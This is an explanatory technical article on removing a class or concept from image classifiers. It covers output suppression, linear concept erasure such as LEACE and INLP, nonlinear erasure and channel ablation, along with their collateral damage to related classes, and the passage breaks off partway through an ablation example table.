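# Removing One Concept from an Image Classifier and Measuring the Collateral Damage

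## What it means to remove a class or concept from an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled photographs. Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard competition set has 1,000 classes, including cartons, brooms, safes and many breeds of dog.

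The owner of a trained classifier may want to remove one class. Someone may have withdrawn permission to use its photographs, the class may be something the system should not recognise, or the network may have learned a misleading cue. Training a new network without that material is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit the existing one. Most of them call this machine unlearning. The class to remove is the forget class, and the others are the retained classes. After an edit, the network may still be able to distinguish the forget class, which is called residual recognition, and it may perform worse on the retained classes, which is called collateral damage. For example, *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) removed the Tibetan terrier, number 200 on ImageNet's list of classes, from two ImageNet classifiers.

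### From photograph to class scores

A photograph of a Tibetan terrier enters the network as a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224, with three colour values each. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide over the grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. The sum is large where the picture contains the pattern that the filter matches. The map of one filter's sums is called a channel. The first layer's channels pick out features such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers apply their filters to the channels of earlier layers instead of the pixels, so they match larger and more specific patterns. *Zoom In*, a study of the inner workings of vision networks, describes how a network builds up a dog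 head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, none of which are unique to the Tibetan terrier.

ResNet-50's last convolutional layer outputs 2,048 channels, each a 7 by 7 map of numbers. Averaging each map gives one number per channel, and researchers call the resulting list of 2,048 numbers the photograph's features. ("Channel" can also mean one number in this list.) Vision transformers, the main alternative design, cut the photograph into patches and exchange information among them instead of sliding filters over the photograph, but they also end in a vector of features.

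The last step belongs to the classifier head, which turns features into one score per class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write the whole classifier as

f(x) = W φ(x) + b

where x is the photograph, φ(x) its features, W a table with one row of weights for each class, and b a list with one extra number, the bias, for each class. The score for "Tibetan terrier" is then w₂₀₀ · φ(x) + b₂₀₀: multiply each feature by the matching weight in row 200, add up the products, and add the bias. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. An edit can therefore act on φ, and so change what the features contain, or it can leave φ alone and change only W and b.

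Forget accuracy is the share of test images of the forget class that the network classifies correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retained classes. A successful edit should lower forget accuracy and keep retain accuracy high. Nearly every study reports both, but retain accuracy can obscure damage to individual classes, because on ImageNet it is an average over 999 classes. If accuracy on one breed fell from 80% to zero and nothing else changed, retain accuracy would drop by 0.08 percentage points.

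### A class, a concept and a pile of photographs

Removing "Tibetan terrier" from an image classifier can mean removing any of three things. The first is a labelled class, which is one row of the classifier's head and the photographs that annotators filed under that name. The second is a visual concept, which is anything that can be seen in pictures, whether or not the list of classes has a name for it; "terrier", "fur" and "watermark" are all concepts in this sense. The third is the influence of particular training images, which is the difference they made to the weights. An edit can remove one of these and leave the others intact.

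*Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows how removing classes can differ from removing a concept. It uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where "boy", "girl", "baby", "man" and "woman" make up the wider group "people". One of the edits it tests is fine-tuning, which here means further training on everything except the boys and girls. This removed the two labelled classes, with accuracy on them falling to 0.67%. But it did not remove the concept of people, because the network still classified 58.18% of the images of people correctly, compared with zero for a network that had never trained on people at all. Since the five classes are equal in size and accuracy on two of them was almost zero, accuracy on the other three must have averaged about 96%.

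The same problem arises when removing "terrier" from an ImageNet classifier. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another, so the head has rows for individual terrier breeds but none for "terrier" itself. It is also not obvious which breeds to include. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) has a group of 26 terrier classes but lists the Tibetan terrier in its group of 31 toy dogs. The American Kennel Club does not count the breed among its terriers.

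A concept can also affect more than one class. Many ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, and researchers already knew that networks used them as a cue for "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random strings of seven characters on 998 photographs and checked, in 20 trained networks, which class scores separated the stamped copies from the clean ones. Besides "carton", they found "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and in one network, GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the watermark. Deleting the carton class would leave nearly all of this sensitivity in place, but a network with the watermark concept removed should still be able to recognise a carton.

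As for particular images, suppose that a dog owner withdraws ten photographs of her Tibetan terrier from the training set. A network that trained without them would very likely still classify most of them correctly, since it had hundreds of other Tibetan terriers to learn from. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make this point with a measure of how far a network has memorised a given image:

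memorisation = P(correct, trained with the image) − P(correct, trained without it)

The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training. The difference is close to zero for a typical photograph, so faithfully removing its influence changes almost nothing. The difference is large for an unusual example, such as a cat labelled as a chair. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the word "untraining" for undoing the effect of given images, reserving "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the images exemplify. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a related distinction between observed information, which appears explicitly in the training data, and latent information, which can be obtained from a trained model although it is not explicit in any training example.

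Removing a concept and deleting training data are the same goal when the images to delete include every training example of the concept. This is nearly true for a labelled class in a clean dataset, so work on class removal can borrow methods and metrics from work on data deletion. However, deleting the "Tibetan terrier" class would leave in the training set any photograph of a Tibetan terrier that was labelled "studio couch", or that an annotator mislabelled as a Lhasa apso.

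### What counts as success

The crudest edit is a single line of code that subtracts a million from b₂₀₀. The network then never predicts "Tibetan terrier", so forget accuracy goes to zero. Retain accuracy cannot fall, because if a retained class had the highest score for a photograph before the edit, it still does afterwards. The edit is perfect by both measures, but it leaves every filter and feature unchanged. This is output suppression, in which the model stops predicting the forget class although its features still separate that class from the others.

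Some published methods do something similar without being described that way. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, removed the cat class from a small network using several existing methods and found that many of them made the cat bias strongly negative. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, made such an edit deliberately. They froze everything below the head and trained the head to reproduce the original scores with the forget class set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds and reduced accuracy on the forget class to zero. Because only the head changed, the features were identical to the original model's.

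Researchers train a linear probe to find out what information about the forget class remains in the edited network's features. They freeze the network, run labelled photographs through it, including some from the forget class, and train a new linear classifier on the resulting features. The probe's accuracy on held-out photographs measures how well a flat boundary in feature space can still separate the forget class from the others.

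However, high probe accuracy on the forget class does not prove that the model kept what it learned from that class. The probe gets fresh labels for the class, and features that the network learned from other dogs may separate a new breed quite well. The edited model should therefore be compared with a retrained model, which is trained from scratch in the same way but without the forget class. Gao and colleagues found that a probe recovers much of the missing class even from a retrained model, so requiring features that reveal nothing about the class would be stricter than requiring that the model never trained on it. Representational removal means only that the features separate the forget class no better than a retrained model's features do. Many edits do not meet even this standard. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a widely used method called SCRUB reached 0% forget accuracy and almost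 99% retain accuracy, but its features stayed far from those of the retrained model.

One can also ask for more, namely that the edited model behave like a retrained model in every respect. The formal version, which Triantafillou and colleagues take over from earlier work on privacy, compares probabilities, since two training runs with different random seeds never give quite the same weights. For every set R of possible weights it requires

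P(retrained model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(edited model in R) + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Small values of ε and δ mean that nobody could reliably tell which procedure had produced a given network. In practice researchers compare outputs or features instead. The retrained model is itself a disputed yardstick. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, report two objections to it: training on two datasets with no image in common can lead to nearly the same weights, so closeness does not prove removal, and a change of training settings can move the retrained model, so distance from one particular copy does not prove failure. It is also costly. Kodge and colleagues did without one on ImageNet for that reason, while Jeon and colleagues, who did retrain a ResNet-50 without five ImageNet classes, needed about 44 hours.

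The standard to apply depends on why the class is being removed. If the purpose is to delete data, the right reference is the retrained model, and an edited model with higher error on the deleted photographs than the retrained model has forgotten too much. Kurmanji and colleagues point out that unusually high error on those photographs can reveal them to a membership inference attack, which tries to work out from a model's outputs which images it trained on. The retrained model is also the reference for the retained classes. If photographs of Tibetan terriers helped the network to tell a Lhasa apso from a Shih-Tzu, a retrained model lacks that help, and a faithful edit must lose it too. *Position* (2026), which concerns language models but uses the same definition, argues that a method that preserves an ability learned from the deleted data may be useful editing but is not unlearning. A loss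 that counts as damage when compared with the original model may therefore also appear in the retrained model.

If the goal is instead to remove a capability, output suppression may be enough when users can reach the classifier only through a service that returns class names. It offers little protection when they can download the weights, because they can discard the head and train another. Only representational removal offers some protection in that case, and even that may not be enough if a retrained model's features already make the forbidden class easy to pick out. Membership inference does not measure whether the capability is gone, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, since a model can still recognise the class even when an attacker cannot tell which photographs it was trained on.

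When the concept to remove is a misleading cue, there may be no forget class. If a classifier relies on a watermark to recognize cartons, its owner wants it to ignore the watermark but still recognize cartons, so neither zero accuracy on cartons nor a model retrained without them would be a sensible goal. The natural test is to add the watermark to clean photographs and see whether the scores change. If others will train new heads on the same features, the cue must be removed from the features too. Bykov and colleagues had some success doing this by leaving out up to 10% of one network's features, those most sensitive to watermarks. A new head trained on the remaining features depended far less on the cue, without a significant loss of accuracy.

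### Why dog breeds are a hard case

Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 118 are dog breeds, numbered 151 (Chihuahua) to 268 (Mexican hairless). There are so many because in 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 other categories with breeds to test whether classifiers could make fine distinctions. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), an account of one entry in that year's dog contest, explains that breeds are hard to classify because two breeds can differ only slightly, while dogs of the same breed can look very different. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that researchers measuring human accuracy on ImageNet had to consult American Kennel Club experts on the harder dogs, and that leaving out the dog classes brought the best human labeller's error below 1.3%.

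Removing one dog breed from a classifier is difficult because the 118 dog classes share similar snouts, ears and coats. A neighbour class is a retained class that the model often confuses with the forget class or represents similarly. Before any edit, the vision transformer that Kodge and colleagues used classified about 10% of Tibetan terrier images as Shih-Tzu and about 8% as Lhasa apso. If an edit is too narrow, the model can still recognise the Tibetan terrier by the features it shares with these breeds. Removing those shared features also affects how the model recognises the Shih-Tzu, and Kodge and colleagues did measure a loss of accuracy on the breeds that the model most often confused with the Tibetan terrier. Anyone who claims to have removed the breed therefore needs to report how well the model still recognises it after the edit and which other classes lose accuracy as a result.

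## Theory: what erasing a direction guarantees

Erasing a direction is the simplest edit that changes the features themselves, and it has the most complete theory. The 2,048 features that ResNet-50 computes for a photograph are the coordinates of a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Write h for that point and u for a direction in the space, scaled to length one. The dot product u · h measures how far the point lies along u, and projecting out u subtracts that component:

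h′ = h − (u · h) u

After the edit, u · h′ is zero for every photograph, and every component perpendicular to u is unchanged. The edit's effect depends on the choice of u.

### Repeated projection

One natural choice is the weight vector of a linear classifier that detects the forget class. Projecting it out removes all the information that classifier uses, but a second classifier trained on the projected features can often still detect the class. This happens because a classifier's weights depend on correlations among the features as well as on the difference between the classes. The weights rarely point exactly along that difference, so some of it survives the projection. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a classifier, projects out its weights, and repeats on the remaining features until no new classifier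 does better than always guessing the most common label.

"Null It Out" used INLP to remove gender from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. Before removal, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%.

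Repetition also removes a lot of other information. Each round deletes one dimension for a yes-or-no concept and more for a concept with many values. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues used 20 rounds of INLP to try to remove 18 parts of speech from the features of BERT, a language model. This deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the two class means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities among other words less.

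### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues showed why the difference between class means is the direction that matters. They proved that a linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the classes' mean features differ.

The first half of the proof assumes that the forget class and the rest have the same mean. The average of a linear score w · h + b over a group equals the score at the group's mean, so any linear score has the same average, say s, in both groups. The usual training losses are convex functions of the score (their graphs curve upwards), so the average loss is never smaller than the loss at the average score. A classifier that gave every photograph the score s would therefore do at least as well. In the second half, the means differ, and a classifier can lower its loss by letting its score rise slightly along the difference.

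The guarantee applies to loss but not to accuracy. Suppose three photographs of the forget class score −1, −1 and 2, and three photographs of other classes score 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but the rule "a negative score means the forget class" classifies four of the six photographs correctly.

Let δ be the mean of the forget class minus the mean of all other photographs. An edit of the form Ph + c, where P is a matrix and c a fixed vector, makes the two means equal exactly when Pδ = 0. Many edits satisfy this, including the useless one that sends every photograph to the same point. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the features least:

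r(h) = h − A⁺ Q A (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all photographs. A is a whitening transformation, which rescales and mixes the features until they are uncorrelated and each has variance one. Q projects onto the directions in which the whitened features vary together with the class label, and A⁺ undoes the whitening. With one forget class set against everything else there is only one such direction, and if the covariance matrix Σ of the features is invertible, the formula reduces to

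r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

So LEACE slides every photograph along δ, by an amount that depends on how far it stands out in the whitened features.

Among all edits of the form Ph + c that equalise the means of the forget class and the rest, LEACE has the smallest average squared distance between original and edited features, whichever inner product defines distance. Suppose two features have mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.5, and the forget class differs from the rest only in the first. Projecting out δ sets the first feature to zero, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first feature with half of the second, which is its best linear prediction from information unrelated to the class, and the mean squared change is 0.75. Both edits prevent linear classifiers from detecting the class, but LEACE keeps more of the original variation.

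On real features, LEACE can avoid much of the collateral damage. It removed the 18 parts of speech from BERT's features by erasing 17 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove gender from BERT's features for short biographies, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. However, the theorem guarantees the smallest movement in feature space, which may not give the smallest loss of accuracy on retained classes. Even a short movement can greatly reduce that accuracy if it runs along a direction the classifier uses to recognise those classes.

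A common mistake is to project out the mean of the forget class instead of the difference between the two means. This sends the forget class's mean to zero but usually leaves the mean of everything else nonzero, so the equal-means condition fails. The two directions coincide only if one first subtracts the overall mean from all features. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) projected the mean direction of one group of images out of the features of CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of class names written as text. Accuracy on the group the edit was meant to remove was still 64.30%.

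### The price of equal means

For a dog breed, making the means equal removes more than representational removal requires. After LEACE erases "Tibetan terrier" against everything else, every linear score, including a score for "dog", must have the same average on Tibetan terriers as on the other 999 classes together. Suppose a dog score averages 1 on the other 117 breeds and 0 on everything that is not a dog. Its average on Tibetan terriers must then be 117/999, or about 0.12, which is close to the average for non-dogs. A model retrained without the breed would very probably still recognize Tibetan terriers as dogs.

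The edit removes less in another respect, because it matches the average Tibetan terrier to the average of all other photographs, not to the average Lhasa apso. A linear classifier that only has to choose between those two breeds may therefore still succeed. Similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed that linear classifiers can fail to recover gender across a whole dataset but still recover it among the nurses.

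*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on chest radiographs. The researchers used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube from an image model's features, then used the edited features to detect a collapsed lung. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The erasure lowered the AUROC of a linear detector for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among images with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit.

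Other edits face the same conflict as LEACE. He et al. prove that when the concept and the task are correlated, no edit can equalise the means both over all images and within each diagnosis without destroying the linear signal for the task. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises them only within each diagnosis. It brought the linear detector back to 0.865, while recognition of the tube within a diagnosis stayed about the same as under LEACE, at 0.767. For a dog breed, the equivalent would be to equalise Tibetan terriers with other dogs instead of with all photographs. The terriers would then still look like dogs to the classifier, which is closer to how a retrained model would treat them.

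### What the guarantee leaves open

LEACE makes the class means equal, but the classes can still differ in spread or shape. Suppose that along some direction half the photographs of the forget class lie at −1 and half at +1, while all others lie at 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a linear classifier gains nothing from this direction, but squaring the values separates the classes perfectly. Real features also contain a lot of nonlinear structure. He and colleagues applied LEACE to the features of four vision models on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. A small neural network tested on new images had an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes.

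The same weakness matters when someone edits a middle layer. Most layers end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum of two filters that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, which in the example above is 1 for the forget class and 0 for everything else. One ordinary layer can therefore turn a difference that linear classifiers could not use into one they can. Belrose and colleagues respond by editing every layer in turn, fitting each edit to activations that have already passed through the earlier edits, a method they call concept scrubbing. Fitting all the edits on the original network and then applying them together may fail, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

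Concept scrubbing changed the behaviour of language models in tests. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This null edit shows that the increase came from the particular directions erased, not from erasing directions in general. It does not show that nonlinear classifiers can no longer detect the concept.

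Editing only the last layer before the classifier head avoids the problem of later nonlinear layers, but it has the same effect on class scores as changing the head and leaving the features alone. If the edit is a projection P of the features h, and the head's weights are W, then W(Ph) = (WP)h. Against anyone who has the network's weights and can remove the projection, the edit is therefore only output suppression. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) acknowledges that its own prediction-time projection blocks the output while the weights still encode the class, so it adds a second stage that trains the last layers to produce features with no component along the forget direction.

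The guarantee is exact only for the photographs used to fit the edit. On new CelebA images, a linear classifier trained on the erased features had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554 instead of 0.5, because the means that the edit equalised were estimates. The remaining squared error grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of images. This is a concern for a single ImageNet class, where the edit has to estimate a mean with 2,048 coordinates from at most 1,300 training photographs. The proof also does not cover drawings, unusual poses or photographs from another source, whose means may differ in directions that the edit left unchanged.

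### Erasing a concept from nonlinear classifiers

Hiding a concept from nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the problem as largely open. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable to erase a concept this thoroughly and leave other information undamaged, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the features could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no erasure method could be expected to find and remove.

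Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, nevertheless made considerable progress in practice. Their idea is that the features of natural images fill only a small, curved part of the space, and that an edit does less damage if it stays within that part. The full version, MANCE++, first uses LEACE to equalise the class means, then projects out the two directions in which the spread of the two classes differs most. It then edits the features over 60 rounds, using a small neural network trained to detect the concept in the edited features. For each image, the network's gradient gives the direction that would change its output fastest. MANCE++ follows only the part of that direction along which similar unedited images vary, and moves each image by at most a tenth of the average distance to its nearest neighbours. It trains a new detector every eight rounds, since removing the easiest evidence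 may expose more.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on CLIP's features for CelebA. For each of the 40 attributes, they trained a new neural network on the edited features and measured how far its accuracy exceeded that of always giving the more common answer. They also measured the loss on five control attributes, which were as unrelated to the erased attribute as possible in one set of tests and as closely related as possible in another. When the erased attribute was "male", for example, the related controls included lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard. The table compares MANCE++ with LEACE and with Obliviator, a nonlinear eraser that Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) introduced in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Each cell shows how many attributes the method erased to within half a percentage point of chance, out of those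 for which at least one of its edits kept the average loss on the controls within the limit.

| Method | Unrelated controls, 1-point limit | Related controls, 1-point limit | Related controls, 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 15 of 39 | 11 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
| Obliviator | 15 of 15 | 2 of 2 | 30 of 30 |
| MANCE++ | 35 of 39 | 15 of 19 | 33 of 38 |

The related controls are the closest equivalent here to neighbour classes. With a one-point limit, MANCE++ had an acceptable edit for 39 attributes when the controls were unrelated, but for only 19 when they were related. Although it was the best of the three methods at erasing attributes to chance, it had no edit within the limit for more than half of them when the controls were related.

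The restriction to natural directions seems to matter. In tests on language models, MANCE++ left between 0 and 1.6 points of accuracy above chance, while a version without the restriction left about 6 to 10 points and often exceeded the limits on damage. The results look somewhat better than they are for two reasons. Avitan and colleagues reported each method's best round as judged on the test images, which favours methods with many rounds over LEACE, which has one. And accuracy above that of always giving the more common answer is a lenient measure for rare attributes. Among 1,000 equally common classes, a classifier that never names the Tibetan terrier is right 99.9% of the time about whether a photograph shows one, so a test on a single breed needs balanced samples or a measure such as AUROC.

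Avitan and colleagues report measurements with one kind of detector and do not claim a guarantee. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee against nonlinear classifiers from two conditions. An encoder must produce features that are statistically independent of the concept, and a decoder must be able to rebuild the original features from these and the concept's value. The first condition is the difficult one, because someone has to achieve independence in training and then verify it on finite data.

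Full independence would not avoid the collateral damage from equal means either. If the features were independent of whether a photograph shows a Tibetan terrier, the features of Tibetan terrier photographs would need the same distribution as those of all other photographs, most of which show no dog.

### Sparing a neighbour class

In the most favourable geometry, removing one class barely changes the others. *POUR* (2025) builds on neural collapse, a pattern in which the feature vectors of each class's photographs cluster tightly around their mean and all the class means are equally far apart. With 1,000 such classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means, measured from the overall mean, is −1/999. Projecting out one mean therefore reduces the squared length of each of the others by about one part in a million.

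A dog breed is closer to some classes than to others. In an example with two features, measured from the overall mean, the forget class has mean t = (1, 0) and a neighbour class has mean n = (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length one, and their dot product is 0.8. The first feature could be a long coat, which both breeds have, and the second could be something that only the neighbour has.

Projecting out t deletes the first feature. The forget class's mean becomes (0, 0), which is the overall mean. The neighbour's mean becomes (0, 0.6), so its squared length falls from 1 to 0.36, a loss of 64%. If the head's row for the neighbour points along n, the neighbour's average score also falls by 64%.

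The alternative is to erase only the part of t that n does not explain. Subtracting from t its component along n gives

t − (t · n) n = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

which is the direction (0.6, −0.8) after scaling to length one. This direction is at right angles to n, so projecting it out leaves the neighbour exactly where it was. But t becomes (0.64, 0.48), which is 0.8 times n. DAMP, the method that Hatami and colleagues propose, applies a residual direction of this kind layer by layer.

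If the head's rows point along t and n, the second edit changes the average forget-class photograph's scores from 1 for its own class and 0.8 for the neighbour to 0.64 and 0.8. The network now labels it as the neighbour, so a test that checks only class names would count the edit as a success. But the photograph's features are a weaker copy of the neighbour's and remain far from the overall mean, so a new classifier could easily separate it from cartons and brooms. If the photographs of each class vary little, the new classifier could also separate the two breeds by the lengths of their feature vectors.

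A cleverer projection faces the same choice. An edit could replace the first feature with 4/3 of the second instead of setting it to zero, which sends t to (0, 0) and n back to (0.8, 0.6). The average neighbour is then unchanged, but both of its features now come from the second one, and any noise in that feature is amplified. He and colleagues note that linear classifiers make identical predictions after projections that delete the same direction, provided they are fully retrained without regularisation. The long coat was evidence for both breeds, so an edit can either delete that evidence for both or keep it for both, and sparing the neighbour means keeping it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard, since a retrained model would probably also represent a Tibetan terrier as something like the neighbour.

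*SCOPE* (2026) formalises both sides of this trade-off for any fixed projection of the last features. It tests deletion by checking whether a new linear probe can recover the forget class, and it defines a separate measure of damage to the retained classes.

*InstantForget* (2026) reports the dilemma in a related problem, removing a backdoor from a classifier. An attacker plants the backdoor so that any picture with a certain mark gets a certain label. LEACE removed the difference between marked and clean pictures with little effect on accuracy, but marked pictures still got the attacker's label because the erased direction represented the ordinary class with that label as much as it represented the mark. *InstantForget* concludes that when the directions for the mark and the class are nearly parallel, a linear edit can remove either too little to change the predictions or too much to preserve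 the class.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, try to avoid the problem in CLIP by splitting an image's features into named concepts. A language model that accepts images lists what is visible in photographs of the forget class, and CLIP's text encoder turns each name into a vector. The method expresses each image's features as a sum of a few of these vectors with positive weights. Further training of the image encoder separates the target concept from the rest of the image, keeps the image's other concepts, and preserves performance on retained classes.

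Their theorem shows when this can be selective. Deleting the target concepts lowers the target's score by at least α times the concepts' total weight, where α is the least overlap between the target's text vector and the deleted concepts. It changes any other score by at most η times that weight, where η is the greatest overlap between that score's text vector and the deleted concepts. The edit is selective if η is much smaller than α. Naming the concepts reveals the overlap but does not reduce it. In the example above, deleting t gives α = 1 and η = 0.8, so the theorem allows the neighbour's score to change by up to 80% of the guaranteed fall in the target's.

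In one version of CLIP, ICED lowered accuracy on the box turtle from 68.00% to 1.20%, while accuracy on the retained classes rose from 48.67% to 50.68%. When the red fox was the target, its accuracy fell from 48.00% to zero and retained accuracy rose from 38.67% to 49.99%. These rises may mean that extra training on the retained classes is hiding damage from the removal. An experiment with aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, measured the effects of removal and extra training separately. Training only to remove the concept lowered retained accuracy from 66.61% to 40.53%. Adding training to preserve other concepts in the same image raised it to 55.92%, and adding training on retained images raised it to 74.61%. These figures measure only the labels that the model assigns, and Lin and colleagues state that ICED offers no formal guarantee that every trace of the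 concept has gone.

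## Ablation experiments: switching off channels

An ablation experiment switches off part of a network, usually a channel in a convolutional network, and measures which abilities the network loses. Switching off the seventh of ResNet-50's 2,048 features has the same effect as projecting out a direction with 1 in the seventh place and 0 everywhere else, so ablation is a special case of linear erasure. Ablation is limited to the channels that training produced, whereas a linear edit can use any direction that fits the forget class. But ablation can be applied in any layer and can permanently remove filters from the network.

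### Ranking channels and switching them off

The simplest way to find the forget class's channels is to compare how strongly each channel responds to photographs of that class and of the retained classes. In *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, Gong, Yang and Tang (2025) take a channel's highest value anywhere in each photograph and average these values separately for the two groups. They then rank the channels by the difference between the two averages.

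A selectivity ratio also takes the size of the response into account. If a channel's average activation is a₁ on the forget class and a₂ on everything else, then

selectivity = (a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

The ratio is 1 for a channel that responds only to the forget class and 0 for one that responds equally to both groups. Ranking channels by difference can give a different order from ranking them by selectivity. A channel that averages 10 on Tibetan terriers and 8 on other photographs has a difference of 2 and a selectivity of 0.11. A channel that averages 1 and 0.1 on the same groups has a difference of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.82. Switching off the first channel would affect how the classifier processes nearly every photograph, while switching off the second might have too little effect to matter.

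Neither number shows whether later layers use the channel. *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) instead uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to a channel's weights would alter the network's predictions. Its score divides the size of the gradient on the forget class by its size on the retained data. The most direct way to rank channels, and the slowest, is to switch off each one in turn and count how many photographs of the forget class the network then gets wrong. Another method, contrastive variance, compares how widely the activations spread on the forget class and on similar classes.

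There are also several ways to switch off a channel. Zeroing sets it to 0 for every photograph, which can change the scores of unrelated photographs too. If a channel averages 5 and has a weight of 0.2 in the head's row for the Lhasa apso, zeroing it lowers the average Lhasa apso score by 1. Mean ablation avoids this shift by fixing the channel at its average value. Damping multiplies the channel's weights by a number between 0 and 1. Pruning deletes the filter, which also makes the network smaller. Gong and colleagues vary the damping by rank. On CIFAR-10, they reduce the weights of the top four filters in a 64-filter layer by 75%, 50%, 40% and 40%.

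### Channels that several classes need

Early ablation studies tested whether single channels matter. One influential study found that switching off highly selective channels hurt overall accuracy no more than switching off others, which suggested that studying such channels could be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy separately for each class.

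The experiment used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One of its channels responded to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Switching off a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Switching off a more selective channel tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-affected class.

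The bed channel also shows why ablation causes collateral damage. It detects beds, which appear in several classes, so switching it off to remove bedrooms would also harm recognition of youth hostels.

Removing a whole class requires switching off more than one channel. Zhou and colleagues chose the channels greedily, switching off whichever one reduced the class's accuracy most and then repeating the search with that channel off. Switching off the top five channels reduced a class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and switching off the top ten reduced it by more than 40%, while switching off random channels made almost no difference. These losses are probably somewhat too large, because validation photographs were used both to choose the channels and to measure the reported accuracy.

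Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found great differences between the 20 first-layer units of a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits. Switching off one of them cut accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 percentage points. Another mattered mostly for the digit 1, and four hardly mattered. Switching off two units together had a stronger effect than the sum of their separate effects, a sign that some units carried the same information.

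Meyes and colleagues then damaged VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, and retrained it with the layers before the damage frozen. Even after losing up to 80% of the filters in one layer, the network regained most of its lost accuracy within one epoch (one pass through the training photographs). This suggests that surviving filters can quickly take over from missing ones during retraining, so a low score just after an ablation is poor evidence of a permanent loss. The retraining included photographs of every class, however, so the result does not show that a removed class would return by itself.

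### Redundant pathways and mixed-purpose channels

*Zoom In* describes how a network can have more than one route to the same answer. InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, has one chain of channels that detects dog heads facing left and a mirror-image chain for heads facing right. The two chains inhibit each other, and a later layer combines them into channels that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

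Suppose we use ablation to study such a network with 100 photographs of one breed. In these photographs, 40 dogs face left, 40 face right and 20 face the camera. The left channel responds to dogs that face left or face the camera, and the right channel responds to dogs that face right or face the camera. The network recognises the breed if at least one of the two channels responds.

| Switched off | Facing left | Facing right | Facing the camera | Total recognised |
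|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Left channel | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
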